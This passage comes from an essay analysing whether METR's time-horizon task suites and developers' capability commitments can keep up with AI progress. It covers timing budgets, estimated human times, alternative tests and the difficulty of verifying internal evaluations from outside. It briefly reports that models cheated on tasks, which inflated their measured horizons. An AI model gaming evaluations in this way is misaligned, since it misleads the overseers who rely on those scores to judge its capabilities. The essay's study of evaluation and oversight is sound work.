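| 196 days | 40 months (summer 2029) | 31 months (summer 2029) |

The two starting points give dates within about three months of each other in every row. The new suite let METR measure stronger models, but it did not change how fast people work or how fast models improve, and the date depends on both.

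Testers can gain some time by reorganising the work. METR chooses tasks that don't split trivially into independent pieces, but a team might still share parts of one. If five people could divide half of a 400-hour task, they would finish in six weeks instead of ten, which would delay the problem by less than three months. Even halving the calendar time of every task would delay it by only one doubling, or 3.6 months.

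The gap is therefore growing, mainly because METR's method compares a model with people who have to do the work first.

### How far the tests have to reach

This diagnosis assumes a commitment to measure every new model's horizon, but OpenAI has committed only to determining whether a model has reached a particular level. If that level corresponded to a month-long task, testers would not need year-long ones, and they could start timing month-long tasks before any model reached that level.

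The latest date for starting depends on where the level lies. These figures again assume 40 hours in November 2026 and a doubling time of 3.6 months:

| Task that marks the level | Time one person needs | Models reach it in | Timing must start within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 hours | 4 weeks | 7 months | 6 months |
| 1,000 hours | 25 weeks | 17 months | 11 months |
| 2,000 hours | 50 weeks | 20 months | 9 months |
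| 4,000 hours | 100 weeks | 24 months | 1 month |

Timing three people on each of 20 examples of the month-long task takes 9,600 hours, just within the hypothetical budget of 10,000 hours. For the two-year task, it takes 240,000 hours and costs $36 million at the same rate. Because each person needs two years to finish, the timing has to begin almost immediately, even though models are two years from being able to do tasks of that length.

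This is the best answer to the pessimistic calculation, and it would be decisive if the frameworks stated their levels in hours. But there is no agreement on how long a task a model must be able to complete before it could automate AI research. Without that figure, testers can't tell whether they have six months or one month, and a developer can't show that its tests include long enough tasks.

### Uncertain and estimated times

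The starting figure matters less than its wide range suggests, because if the true horizon is twice the estimate, testers run out of time only one doubling time earlier. Cheating makes a larger difference. If the horizon doubles every four months, testers have about two years counting from GPT-5.6 Sol's 11.3 hours in June 2026, but less than six months counting from 270 hours.

The human testers' times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed attempts, small samples and tasks that nobody had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would shift the date by about four months. The case therefore depends more on the trend than on any one measurement.

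Even the trend may be somewhat misleading. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the results of 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A model could therefore move from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Difficulty rose more steadily above half an hour, so this finding does not undermine forecasts that start from 16 or 40 hours. But those forecasts still assume that the pattern continues for tasks much longer than any in the data.

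METR has largely stopped timing people as they complete tasks, and Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. An expert can estimate the length of a 400-hour task in an afternoon, so good enough estimates would remove the delay of waiting for people to finish. At the current rate of model improvement, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two misdates a capability by only 3.6 months.

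An error that grows with task length is a greater danger, since people often underestimate large projects. If experts estimate 40-hour tasks correctly but guess 400 hours for tasks that take 800, then a horizon that appears to grow tenfold in a year, from 40 to 400 hours, has actually grown twentyfold, and its doubling time is 2.8 months instead of 3.6. METR may also have given its hardest tasks to its best people. ErnestScribbler could not test for this related bias and asked for the data.

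METR could check for such errors by timing one person on each of five 400-hour tasks, which would take 2,000 hours in total and finish in ten weeks. That would not be enough to correct the estimates precisely, but it would probably show whether they were badly wrong.

### Other ways of testing

Some tests don't require anyone to repeat the work. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI model and a person achieve the same improvement. METR applied it to a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It put the human cost of a 1 per cent gain in speed at about 16 hours, or $2,500, based on interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimate. Six AI models then tried to improve on a record from March 2026, and their expenditure horizons were between zero and $3,300.

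The contributors had already done the human work, so METR did not have to wait for it. The method also counts small improvements instead of recording only success or failure. But few projects have such a clear public record, and two people's memories are weak evidence of how much effort the human work took. They had spent most of their time on ideas that failed, which is easy to forget in an interview.

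AI models might also write the tests. METR asked some models to design evaluations its researchers could use, and Newsroom America reports that the staff found none of the evaluations useful. METR graded the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", whereas every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. Models may become useful for this before long, but a developer would then depend on AI systems to design the tests for their successors.

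Developers can also study the work their own staff give to AI. OpenAI found that its agents' unaided success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October 2026 on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. These tasks are shorter than METR's hardest ones, but the agents still failed more than half of them, so the tests can still measure much more improvement.

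Ramez Naam, an author and investor, thinks such figures discredit forecasts based on METR's chart. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that real work is much messier than METR's tasks. Faisal reports Naam's calculation that models succeed 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart give figures 33 and 41 times higher. Naam adds that the task length for 80 per cent success at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted.

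Naam is persuasive about the level, but OpenAI's figures do not clearly show slower growth. With *k* equal to 1, the simple curve converts them to a 50 per cent horizon of about 0.9 hours in March and between 2.6 and 3.2 hours in October. That is a doubling every 3.8 to 4.6 months, close to METR's rate. This estimate depends on the value of *k* and on OpenAI's mix of tasks staying the same, and it covers only seven months at one company. If the horizon started at 3 hours in October and doubled every four months, testers would have about 31 months before timing a task took longer than a doubling. So if real work is the right standard, they have more than twice the 14 months calculated from METR's new suite.

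Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, made a similar point about reliability in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, written after the Mythos result. He wrote that METR's tasks were too easy only at a 50 per cent success rate, and that they could still distinguish between models at 80 or 95 per cent. With *k* equal to 1, the 80 per cent horizon is a quarter of the 50 per cent one, which gives testers two more doublings, or about seven months. METR says that measuring a 99 per cent horizon would require many more tasks, and that a few broken ones could distort the result.

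For an autonomy threshold, though, succeeding half the time may be enough. If attempts are independent, a model that can try three times and recognise success has a seven in eight chance of succeeding at least once. But attempts often aren't independent. On tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and varied only on the rest. A high standard of reliability suits an employer deciding whether to trust a model with the accounts, but it is less useful for judging whether the model could ever do something dangerous.

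Witkin rejects the measure altogether in *Against the METR graph*. He argues mainly that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR drew its human testers from a small and biased sample. METR concedes much of the first point, and says its testers probably take longer than professionals who already know a project. If Witkin is right, though, the commitment is in a worse position than the calculation suggests, because developers would have even fewer ways to measure autonomy.

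### Whether developers need this measure

Evaluators don't need a task suite to judge whether a model has reached a threshold. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Zvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, their 5 November report estimated that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The researchers attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own framework.

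This evidence is more relevant to what the frameworks cover than a score on programming tasks. An 11-week investigation also needn't get longer as models improve, whereas timing people takes longer as the tasks get longer. Developers could therefore still judge their models despite the ceiling of METR's suite.

The drawback is that outsiders can't check the result. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence because it might have helped competitors. OpenAI could legally have stopped METR from publishing conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol that used confidential information, although METR says the company's review changed none of them. METR warned readers not to treat that evaluation as formal oversight. Anthropic has promised six METR staff access similar to an employee's, but at its own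 discretion.

A developer may thus have enough evidence to keep its promise while the public lacks the means to confirm that the promise was kept. Task suites are useful partly because outside groups can run them on any model they can access, but they become less useful for this each time a model becomes too capable for them to measure.

### What would show the gap closed

A developer would first have to say what results would count as reaching a capability level such as OpenAI's Critical. It could name a task length and a success rate, or a measured increase in the speed of its research. Testers would then have a fixed target.

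For a task suite, the best evidence would be a good number of tasks on both sides of that target, with the newest model failing most of those at or above it. The result should also hold under reasonable changes in scoring. If the target were 160 hours, for instance, GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below it (at 11.3 or 71 hours) or above it (at 270 hours) depending on the scoring, so the test would be inconclusive. Testers would need to prevent the cheating or review enough attempts by hand to agree on how to count it.

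Estimated human times would be acceptable if people had timed a sample of the longest tasks and the measured times agreed with the estimates. An internal investigation could replace the suite if independent evaluators saw the underlying data and could publish their conclusion without the developer's consent.

Testers would also have to deliver results before each model's release, for several models in a row. One good test suite is weak evidence, since models had nearly saturated METR's January tests by February. At the present pace, the best model's horizon would grow about a hundredfold in two years. If testers kept their longest tasks well beyond that horizon throughout that period, it would be fair to say that their capacity had caught up.
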